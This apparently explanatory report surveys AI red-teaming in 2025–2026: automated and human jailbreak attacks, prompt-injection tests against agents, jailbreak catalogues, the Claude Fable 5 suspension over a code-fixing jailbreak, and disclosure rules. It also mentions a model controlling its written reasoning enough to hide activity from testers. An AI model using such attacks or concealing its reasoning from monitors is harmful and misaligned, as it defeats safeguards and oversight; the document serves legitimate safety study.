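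UK AISI has made its procedures easier to pass on by publishing principles for evaluating safeguards, the Inspect software and, in June 2026, more of its internal research tools. It can't publish working attacks as freely, so new testers have to learn those from colleagues. The institute's experience also seems to transfer to new subjects. In 2026 its red team attacked the monitors that AI companies use internally to watch their own models, which takes much the same skill as getting past a monitor that watches customers.

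Stronger models are making some of these procedures less reliable. UK AISI planned to read summaries of Astra's reasoning during cyber tests, but up to 80% were missing in long simulated attacks. According to OpenAI, Astra made its reasoning follow a constraint set by UK AISI in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control over its written reasoning could hide what it is doing from testers who rely on that reasoning. UK AISI didn't test whether Astra would evade a monitor. It hadn't been able to complete its tests with Astra acting as an agent, and limited time made its analysis shallower.

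Government institutes have limited time to test models partly because they depend on developers' consent. UK AISI has no regulatory power, and developers don't tell it how they train their models. It has still widened its access by signing a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and one with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers safeguard testing. Developers get free expert help in return, which gives them a reason to keep cooperating even without a law that requires it. They will have less reason to cooperate if private testers can provide the same help with less risk of public criticism.

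The institutes' dependence may also affect what they publish. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes outside evaluators as both independent checks on companies' claims and partners who help companies improve. These roles conflict when a company's safeguards are bad. A partner can report the flaws privately, but the public needs to know which company has them. UK AISI's trends report didn't name the developer of the model that took 30 minutes to break or of the one that took ten times as long. UK AISI also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies. Some secrecy is unavoidable for work on weapons, but an institute could name a weakly defended model without publishing the jailbreak.

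UK AISI and CAISI can test open-weight models without permission. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed leading closed American models at cyber tasks. Their partnership had by then lasted more than two years and continued through both name changes. If developers withdrew access, the institutes could probably keep up this kind of testing more easily than tests that depend on that access, but it would leave out the most heavily defended models.

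Other countries could not easily replace either institute. An international network included ten similar bodies in November 2024. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run joint tests and met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common methods, but membership doesn't guarantee access to models. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

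## Whether human attack skill keeps its value against stronger models, 2025 to 2026

Every form of outside testing needs people who can make a model fail. Many jailbreaks work by misleading the model about what a request is for, and it is hard to mislead someone who understands the situation better than you do. If this also holds for language models, testers may need to be about as capable as the model they attack. Larger prizes and better access would then help only up to a point.

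Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by having language models attack each other, which let them measure attacker and target on the same scale.

### A forecast from the capability gap

Researchers took 22 open-weight models and removed their refusal training, because a model that refuses harmful requests will usually refuse to write jailbreaks too. These models then attacked 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in more than 600 pairings. The attackers used up to four published methods that imitate how people write jailbreaks, and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers used a separate model afterwards to classify which answers were successes, and kept the result of the best method for each pairing.

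They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as physics, law and psychology. Higher-scoring attackers succeeded more often, and higher-scoring targets were generally harder to break. Success rates fell quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's.

A gap in percentage points would hide a lot near the top of the exam, where going from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of the remaining mistakes. Panfilov and colleagues instead converted each score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and defined the gap δ as the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. For each target, they fitted a straight line relating δ to the log-odds of the attack success rate s. Leaving out four early Llama models that did not fit the pattern, the median line was:

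ln(s/(1 − s)) = 1.73δ − 0.79

To forecast how human testers would do, they assumed that a person would score 89.8% on the exam. Suppose this person attacks a model that scores 95%. The person's log-odds are about 2.18 and the model's are 2.94, so δ is about −0.77:

1.73 × (−0.77) − 0.79 ≈ −2.12

s = 1/(1 + e^2.12) ≈ 11%

The same formula gives these results for other targets:

| Target's exam score | Predicted success rate of the human tester |
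|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8%, the same as the tester's | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

On this forecast, human testers would not suddenly become useless when models overtook them, but they would find less and less.

### From model attackers to people

No people took part in the experiment. The strongest attacker scored about 62% on the exam, so the forecast extrapolates to an attacker far more capable than any the researchers tested.

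The assumed score of 89.8% is also doubtful. Few people could get close to 90% on an exam that covers law, chemistry and engineering, and a gifted jailbreaker might do much worse. For someone who would score 50%, the formula predicts a success rate of about 2% against a model that scores 85%. Yet in Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge, five contestants each broke 924 of the 968 combinations of model and task. The comparison is loose because they were attacking agents rather than asking for harmful information. Still, it suggests that exam scores leave out much of what makes a person good at attacking models.

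The contestants also had far more than 25 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an 11% chance within 25 attempts would become about 99% within 1,000. The real figure would be lower, since some requests fail with every approach a tester can think of. Still, the forecast is about short attacks, and UK AISI's testers can work on one system for hours or weeks.

Panfilov and colleagues also note that a person who finds a trick that works on one harmful request can try it on the next, whereas their attackers started over with each request.

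Developers can also make a model much harder to break than its exam score would suggest. The four early Llama models resisted attacks unusually well, perhaps because of heavier safety training, which also made some of them refuse harmless requests. In both Gray Swan contests described earlier, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Those contests mostly compared leading models, whereas Panfilov and colleagues' targets ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes any effect of capability easier to see.

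The experiment is good evidence that weak attackers struggle against strong models when both sides use roughly the methods available in 2025, but it is little help in predicting when human testers will stop finding anything.

### People and software against the same defences

A more direct test came in October 2025 with *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some defences changed the model's instructions, some trained the model on known attacks, and others added filters or hidden checks.

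The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had often tested them against fixed lists of old attacks or fairly weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defended system's behaviour. Their software succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One model trained to resist injections failed against 2% of the fixed attacks in a standard test and 96% of the adaptive ones. One of the more resistant filters failed 71% of the time.

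The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. The contestants attacked only some of the 12 defences. The paper lists human attacks on eight in one place, but its description of the contest mentions only five. As a group, the contestants beat every challenge they were set, though some individuals did not beat them all.

People and an automated search attacked the same 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and usually a defence. The search broke 69% of them, with up to 800 attempts at each, while the human participants together broke all 29. Only three participants tried every scenario, however. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search.

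The crowd clearly beat the software, but a typical participant probably wouldn't have. Up to several hundred people attacked each scenario, while the software had only one run, and its results varied a lot between runs. If each run had an independent 69% chance of breaking any scenario, three runs would break 97% of them. The true figure would be lower, because runs often fail on the same scenarios, but extra runs would have narrowed the gap.

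Extra attempts within a run helped less, since the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Another person could bring a different idea, so a varied group of testers is more valuable than one tester working the same total hours, at least until software becomes equally varied.

Attack software has improved since then. The automated attack that the AI Security Institute introduced in February 2026 can produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Help Net Security later reported that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, had beaten human red teamers on a prompt injection test. By 2026 it was no longer safe to assume that the best human attackers would find flaws that software missed.

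Manual search is worth less when software can do it, particularly when the goal is fixed and the software can measure how close each attempt came. Someone still has to choose the goal and design the scoring, and mistakes in the scoring can waste the whole effort. One of Nasr and colleagues' automated attackers learned to get high scores by exploiting a known quirk of language models, so those scores showed nothing about the defence. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand to confirm they were real.

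UK AISI kept testing models with expert attackers after February, and its team still needed hours to break a leading system. This suggests that automation changed the experts' work more than it removed the need for them, although the institute may have used its new software in some of that testing.

### How human attacks train automated ones

Automated attackers also rely on ideas that people had first. Nasr and colleagues' search tried many formats and disguises, but at a glance they saw no strategy that was completely new to published work and the internet. Panfilov and colleagues note that automated methods have not found some human-discovered approaches without help, and that these approaches carry over well between models. But software with access to a model's internal workings can find strange but effective inputs that people miss.

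Gray Swan has built a business on combining human and automated attacks. Its automated attacker, Shade, keeps attacking a customer's system in different ways to look for weaknesses, and Forbes describes the human contest data behind Shade as the company's advantage. The software company Snowflake uses Gray Swan's products to test the AI agents it sells. One test looks for hidden instructions on outside websites that could make an agent email confidential earnings information to an attacker.

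This makes new kinds of human attack more valuable than variations on familiar ones, which add little to Shade's training data. A new kind of attack could help Shade against many customers' systems. Individuals wrote most of the attacks that worked most widely in Gray Swan's injection contest, so a few inventive contestants may be worth more to the company than thousands of competent ones.

Training Shade on contest attacks also makes the contests less attractive to contestants, because Gray Swan pays a prize once while Shade can keep using what it learned from the attack. If software finds most of the easy flaws before a contest opens, beginners may also have fewer chances to earn money while they learn, which would make it harder to replace the experts who leave. A company that trained its software on contest data could then get fewer of the new human attacks that the software needs.

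### Agents against security professionals

Testing an AI agent can also involve looking for conventional software flaws, as when CAISI combined two such flaws with a hijacking attack on ChatGPT agent. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025), a study by researchers from Stanford University, Carnegie Mellon University and Gray Swan, measured how well people and AI agents find such flaws.

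In one study, ten security professionals were each paid $2,000 to spend at least ten hours looking for flaws in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. AI agents searched the same network. Each valid finding earned points for its severity and for the skill needed to find and exploit it.

The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS. Its supervisor divides the work among other agents, and the system checks findings before submitting them. One version, which used models from several developers, came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. Another, which used only GPT-5, beat five of them.

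The software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5 beat only two professionals when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and none in CyAgent, a research system. Claude Sonnet 4 refused the task entirely in Anthropic's Claude Code but never refused in ARTEMIS. Saying that "GPT-5 is better than half of security professionals" would therefore leave out much of what produced the result.

Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the agents' reports were less reliable. Of the professionals' 71 findings, 69 (97%) were valid, compared with 15 of the 22 (68%) submitted by the two versions of ARTEMIS. Rejecting false reports takes time, which offsets some of the saving. A researcher also watched the agents throughout in case they did something dangerous, while the university's IT staff monitored the network.

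As in Nasr and colleagues' contest, participants found different things. The professionals found 49 separate flaws, most of which only one or two of them noticed. One professional's score therefore understates what an organisation would gain by hiring several.

Four of the authors were affiliated with Gray Swan, which sells automated testing and so benefits from evidence that it works. ARTEMIS's code is public, however, so others can check it. The larger problem is that the comparison used models from 2025 and is now out of date. By the spring of 2026, UK AISI had found that newer models could carry out a long simulated network attack much faster than a skilled person. An agent built on those models would probably rank higher, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would also send fewer false reports.

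### How a library of attacks ages

Old human attacks can also remain useful without training anything, because testers can store them and try them on each new model. 0DIN runs a bounty for jailbreaks and sells a scanner for finding security flaws in AI systems. When a new model comes out, it tries the jailbreaks in its catalogue. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported how many still worked on three Anthropic models:

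| Anthropic model | Old attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 130 |
| Opus 4.8 | 91 |
| Fable 5 | At least 11 |

The number fell by 30% after the first upgrade and by as much as 88% after the second. The second fall may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. Hall doesn't say how many jailbreaks the catalogue held or how many 0DIN had tried by then. 0DIN also did the counting itself, and it has a commercial interest in showing that old attacks still work.

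If most of the fall is real, the cause might be Fable 5's unusually strict classifiers rather than its greater capability, since the classifiers could have stopped a large share of the old jailbreaks by themselves. Gray Swan's stored injection attacks also seemed to lose some of their effect between two generations of Google's Gemini. A library of stored attacks therefore seems likely to lose value quickly, but not at any fixed rate.

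Even a complete count would not show how hard a model is to break. When Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini without any added defence, a standard set of fixed attacks never worked, but their adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases, typically after about 58 attempts. A developer that tried only the fixed attacks would have thought the model was secure.

Stored attacks are better suited to checking whether a developer has reintroduced a vulnerability it had fixed. These checks cost little and don't need a skilled person each time. A library of stored attacks therefore reduces repetitive work, but people still have to invent new attacks to add to it.

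### The parts of a tester's skill

So far, "skill" has mostly meant finding a prompt that works. A good tester also has to judge whether the answer is dangerous, imagine how a real attacker would use the model, and report the problem so that others can reproduce it. These skills depend on the model to different degrees.

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) provide some evidence on all four in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, although they did not divide the work this way. In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT had made the hobby popular, they interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The group included security researchers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time, for fun or out of curiosity.

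Finding prompts is the skill that depends most on the model. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed noticed attacks ceasing to work from week to week during the study. The researchers sorted what the interviewees did into 12 broad strategies and 35 specific techniques, and found that the techniques often became outdated sooner than the strategies. When a prompt stops working, someone who understands the strategy behind it can look for a new way to apply it, rather than having to start again like someone who only memorised the prompt.

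But many testers can't easily explain this understanding. One interviewee relied on "snap judgments about what techniques will work", built up through long experience with particular models. A new model may behave differently enough to make some of those judgements wrong. Knowledge of persuasion could last longer. Panfilov and colleagues found that their attacker models' success correlated more closely with exam scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with scores in science and engineering. But better models scored higher in nearly every subject, so this doesn't show that knowing psychology makes anyone a better attacker.

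Judging whether an answer is dangerous depends more on knowing the subject than on knowing the model's safeguards. A chemist who can spot a mistake in a dangerous procedure can do so whichever model wrote it. But OpenAI warned that fewer people will know enough to do this as models improve.

Panfilov and colleagues' work suggests that writing a successful attack prompt and judging which prompts are promising are separate abilities. Using a more capable model to grade an attacker's prompts made it easier to pick out the most promising one, but the attacker was no more likely to have written a successful prompt among its 25 attempts. By the same logic, a developer can pair a jailbreaker with a chemist and replace either one when that person's knowledge becomes outdated.

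Testers can sometimes judge an attack more easily by designing the test so that they already know the answer. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues wrote the model's hidden instructions himself, so he could tell whether an attack had really exposed them. This works equally well on a more capable model, but it doesn't help with a request for a new weapon, because the tester has no known answer to compare with the model's.

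**Modelling an attacker** means working out who might misuse the model, what they already have and whom they could hurt. One interviewee pointed out that a rude answer matters little if only the person who provoked it can see it. The same trick could do harm if it made a chatbot on social media insult other people. That reasoning applies to any model, but more harms are possible when models can send emails, spend money or attack networks. Testers then need to know how those systems work and what criminals want from them.

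Contests give people little practice at choosing an attacker's goal and situation, because the organisers usually choose both. The interviewees may not have been very good at this either. They said they had no wish to cause harm, and curious people may not think of the attacks that would appeal to a thief.

**Reproducing and reporting** a flaw depends least on the model. A tester has to record what happened, repeat it and avoid claiming more than the evidence supports. One interviewee described people who ran a single prompt 100 times, got 12 toxic answers and concluded that the model was "12% toxic". They had tested only one prompt, so the result was little evidence of how the model behaves in general.

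Most of the interviewees had no organised way to record their prompts or the model's answers, and many thought they should. Some kept notes in several applications. Record-keeping seems easier to teach than the intuition needed to find a jailbreak. The security professionals in Lin and colleagues' experiment, who work in a field with established habits of verification, submitted almost no false reports.

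Reporting will still take more work as models become more capable. To reproduce an attack on an agent, a developer may need the same tools, files and websites as well as the prompt. The model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Testers who already keep careful records only have to add to them, so they are better placed than those who rely on a favourite prompt that may no longer work.

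Most bounties and contests reward finding attack prompts, the part of the skill that loses value fastest and where software is most clearly catching up with people. The 2024 DEF CON contest was an exception because it eventually paid only for evidence of systematic failures, which gave participants a reason to learn how to test a model as well as how to break it.

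## The Claude Fable 5 suspension and the rules for reporting jailbreaks, summer 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 because of a disputed jailbreak, and Anthropic shut the model down worldwide for more than two weeks. Amazon, whose researchers reported the jailbreak, is a major investor in Anthropic, and Anthropic had worked with US officials on testing models for nearly two years. Despite these ties, they had no agreed way to decide how serious the finding was.

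### Testing before the launch

Before the release, Anthropic ran a bounty in which participants attacked Fable 5's safeguards for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to a company statement quoted by ITPro. By the calculation used for the 2024 bounty, the success rate could still be as high as about one every 330 hours. Outside red-teaming organisations then tried and found no universal jailbreak either.

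UK AISI got further, developing a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extending it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports this, citing Anthropic's safety report on the model. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* says Anthropic acknowledged "early progress" towards a universal jailbreak. The attack presumably unlocked too few kinds of request to count as universal, since Anthropic still maintained on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

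Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". An official who knew only about the bounty would have had more reason for alarm at a jailbreak three days after launch than one who also knew what UK AISI had done.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. When its classifiers flag a request about a sensitive subject such as hacking or biology, they pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected to divert some legitimate work, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

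Soon afterwards a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past the safeguards, and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It added that the separate classifiers keep running even when someone talks the model out of refusing. The handover to Opus 4.8 makes jailbreak claims harder to check, because a tester also has to establish which model wrote the answer.

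On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called government officials to share its researchers' report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of that Friday differ. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and didn't explain the threat. Both accounts could be true if the earlier conversations were less specific than the official suggested.

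At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m. According to CNAS, the government had never before used export control powers to restrict an AI model.

### What the Amazon researchers found

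The fullest outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty. Anthropic had privately sent her Amazon's report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but produced patches when asked to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

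Kahn (2026) pointed out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. Moussouris didn't consider this a jailbreak. She argued that defenders need models to fix code, and that a developer can't remove the ability without making the model worse at defence.

Anthropic gave a similar account. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. In Anthropic's tests of other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

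Most of the people making these claims had something at stake:

- Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and it ran the comparison with other models itself.
- Moussouris did not work for Anthropic, but the company had chosen her as a reviewer. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.
- About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. By Moussouris's account, her fellow signatories hadn't read the report, so their letter is better evidence of what other models can do than of what Amazon found.
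- Amazon gains when its investment in Anthropic does well, but it also sells models of its own. It declined to discuss its conversations with governments.
- The officials who spoke anonymously were defending their own administration's decision.

They largely agreed on what the researchers did but disagreed about how dangerous it was. The experiment couldn't resolve that disagreement because it used known or planted flaws. A better test would have used the same request with code containing flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. If Fable 5 had found those too, the technique would have exposed the abilities that worried the government. Anthropic's account of 30 June includes no such test, although the company said the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

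### How the models came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce".

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. If 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The danger is probably smaller than that figure suggests. Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate suspicious activity.

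The figure also covers only one technique. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Fable 5 can still identify the vulnerabilities, because the classifier catches the request and doesn't change what the model can do. A different request might get past the classifier.

Anthropic acknowledged that the fix, a new classifier, blocks more harmless requests from ordinary users during routine coding and debugging. These requests then go to Opus 4.8. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from working and waste computing power.

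According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also reported that CAISI had verified the 99% figure, but that claim does not appear in Anthropic's announcement. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted them, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the department needed to take the model away from everybody.

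### A finding nobody could grade

Anthropic had always expected people to find narrow jailbreaks. It aimed to make universal ones very hard to produce and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. It therefore treated Amazon's finding as routine and warned that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. 0DIN later reported at least 11 older jailbreaks that still worked on Fable 5, so a rule that models must have no jailbreaks would have kept it off the market.

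A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that officials wouldn't have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" so that Fable 5 could return, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. Neither side could point to a previously agreed rule for which jailbreaks call for a patch and which call for a shutdown.

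Political distrust also seems to have played a part, alongside the lack of a rule. Kahn relayed an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic had made matters worse by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration was openly hostile to Anthropic and questioned whether national security was its real motive. An agreed scale wouldn't have removed that distrust, but it would have forced officials to say which part of the grade they disputed.

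### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

For nearly two decades, conventional security has used a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, the group of trusted organisations with access to Mythos.

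In the early draft, which Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: none or "informational" (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output is as good as an expert's or greatly speeds up experts' work | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
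| Breadth | The technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | One or two simple prompts produce a working attack | The attacker needs great skill with language models and many attempts |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

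The grader scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 regardless of its scores on the other axes. Otherwise, the grader adds up the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. A developer that wants a lower grade for its own model therefore has to dispute the scores.

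Anthropic illustrates the scale with the Log4Shell flaw described earlier. In December 2021, no other tool could find the flaw, so a jailbreak that found it would have had a large capability gain. But it would have scored zero for breadth if it worked only on Log4Shell, and zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher had kept it secret. The total might then have been too low for a flaw in such widely used software. Reviewers could have raised the level, because one of Anthropic's reasons for doing so is that a technique, even a narrow or unreliable one, finds a critical, hard-to-find vulnerability in widely deployed software.

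Today the same jailbreak would stop at the first axis and get level 0, even if the prompt were public and worked first time.

Amazon's finding also gets level 0 if Anthropic's description is right. By that description, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit code, so an attacker gained nothing from Fable 5 and the grading stops at the first axis.

If the same request also exposed flaws that other models miss, the capability gain would be above zero and the other three axes would count. Discoverability would get full marks because newspapers had printed the request. Ease of weaponisation would score in the middle, since the prompt was simple but turning the output into scripts took manual work. Breadth would depend on how many kinds of flaw the request could find. Most of the grade therefore depends on the comparison with other models, which Anthropic ran itself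 in this case.

### Problems with the scale

Measuring capability against existing tools makes sense for one jailbreak at a time, but the scale can show only how much one developer's lapse adds to the danger, not the total danger. Moussouris expected many models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. A jailbreak that exposes Mythos-level hacking might be rated critical now and informational once several freely available models can do the same, even though attackers would then be far more dangerous.

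On 26 June, before Anthropic described its axes, CNAS had proposed a different set: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's breadth and discoverability, and "unlocks" covers how dangerous the answers are and whether people could already get them elsewhere. Depth, which has no equivalent on Anthropic's scale, measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task in which the model acts by itself. Depth matters more as models become better agents, because an attacker may need a jailbreak to keep working for hours.

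Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, warned that CVSS had misled people who used it alone to decide what to fix. CVSS measures how bad a flaw could be, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected computer matters. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced rules based on CVSS scores with a decision process that considers factors like these. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is likewise less serious than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers, but Anthropic's scale gives both the same grade.

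Resilient Cyber also argued that companies shouldn't own the scale used to grade their products. It preferred an existing project at OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, so the recommendation isn't neutral. The objection to company ownership is still valid, because Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale on which the jailbreak that took its model offline scores zero.

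Some common scale will be necessary however good safeguards become. According to Resilient Cyber, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show how long it would take to find a prompt that works, which developers can still influence.

### Who can report a jailbreak

A grade is useful only if the finding reaches somebody who can act on it. In August, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argued that findings often don't. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for OpenAI and other developers. FAR.AI might benefit if developers opened up more of this work, but both men know from experience what happens to reports.

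They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they had. SpaceXAI asked people to email reports about its models instead. Barton-Cooper emailed a report in October 2025, after a universal jailbreak produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

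The non-disclosure agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties can keep a jailbreak secret indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements also don't clearly allow a participant to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. If that is right, a bounty could leave a dangerous jailbreak working on other developers' models after the sponsor has fixed its own.

People who aren't accepted into the bounty program, or who won't sign its agreement, have nowhere safe to send a biological or chemical jailbreak. Some publish on social media instead, which gives criminals the technique before the developer has a fix. Others don't take part at all.

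Developers also grade the reports themselves, often with marking schemes that participants can't see. They like to announce that a model has withstood outside testing, so they lose some good publicity each time they accept a jailbreak as universal. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own deadlines and don't promise to fix anything. Individual researchers have even less influence than FAR.AI.

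When the grading criteria and the submissions are both secret, outsiders can't tell whether a rejection was fair. That doesn't mean developers routinely score jailbreaks lower than they deserve. Anthropic paid out for a borderline case in its 2025 demonstration and published the winners' names.

### Why developers limit reporting

The strongest reason for secrecy is that an unfixed jailbreak is dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would still forbid participants to publish harmful answers or complete prompts, but they object to secrecy agreements that continue after the danger has passed. Under coordinated disclosure, the practice in conventional security, researchers usually wait a few months for a fix before they publish, and in the meantime they can privately warn other companies with the same problem.

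Google gives a different reason for excluding jailbreaks. It says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that people should use the reporting tools built into its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. They could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form about illegal content, but they couldn't explain how the jailbreak worked or find out what happened to their report. They also disputed that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

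The Fable 5 case gives each side some support. Anthropic blocked the reported technique within about two weeks, so a fix needn't take long. But the fix targeted one technique and made the model less useful for ordinary programming, so Google would have good reason not to promise a quick, complete repair for every jailbreak. That doesn't justify turning reports away, because a developer needs to know about problems that take a long time to fix at least as much as those it can fix quickly.

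Fear of lawsuits may also discourage developers from accepting reports. If someone uses a jailbreak to cause harm, a record that the developer knew about it could help the victims prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who raised this possibility in 2024. The explanation is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't cite any developer that gives it as a reason, and outsiders couldn't tell whether a developer ignored reports out of fear of lawsuits or because it was short of staff.

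### Where reports could go

The remedies differ mainly in who receives a report and who decides when the public may learn about it.

| Remedy | Who receives reports | Who controls publication | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open cyber programme | Anthropic | The researcher, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Open, for Fable 5 |
| CNAS's proposal | CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) | The government | Proposed |
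| FLARE-AI with CERT/CC | An independent coordinator | The coordinator, after a limited period for a fix | Early version released in July |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | The agreement covers sharing among members | Agreement in place, extent of use unpublished |

Anthropic's programme is the most open of any developer's. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 through HackerOne without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and can report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and it has kept biology jailbreaks under the stricter rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference comes from outside pressure, because the government had shut Fable 5 down over a cyber jailbreak and Anthropic needed to show that it handled those well. Another explanation is that a leaked biology jailbreak could do more lasting harm. That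 might justify a longer wait before publication, but not permanent silence about a jailbreak the company has already fixed.

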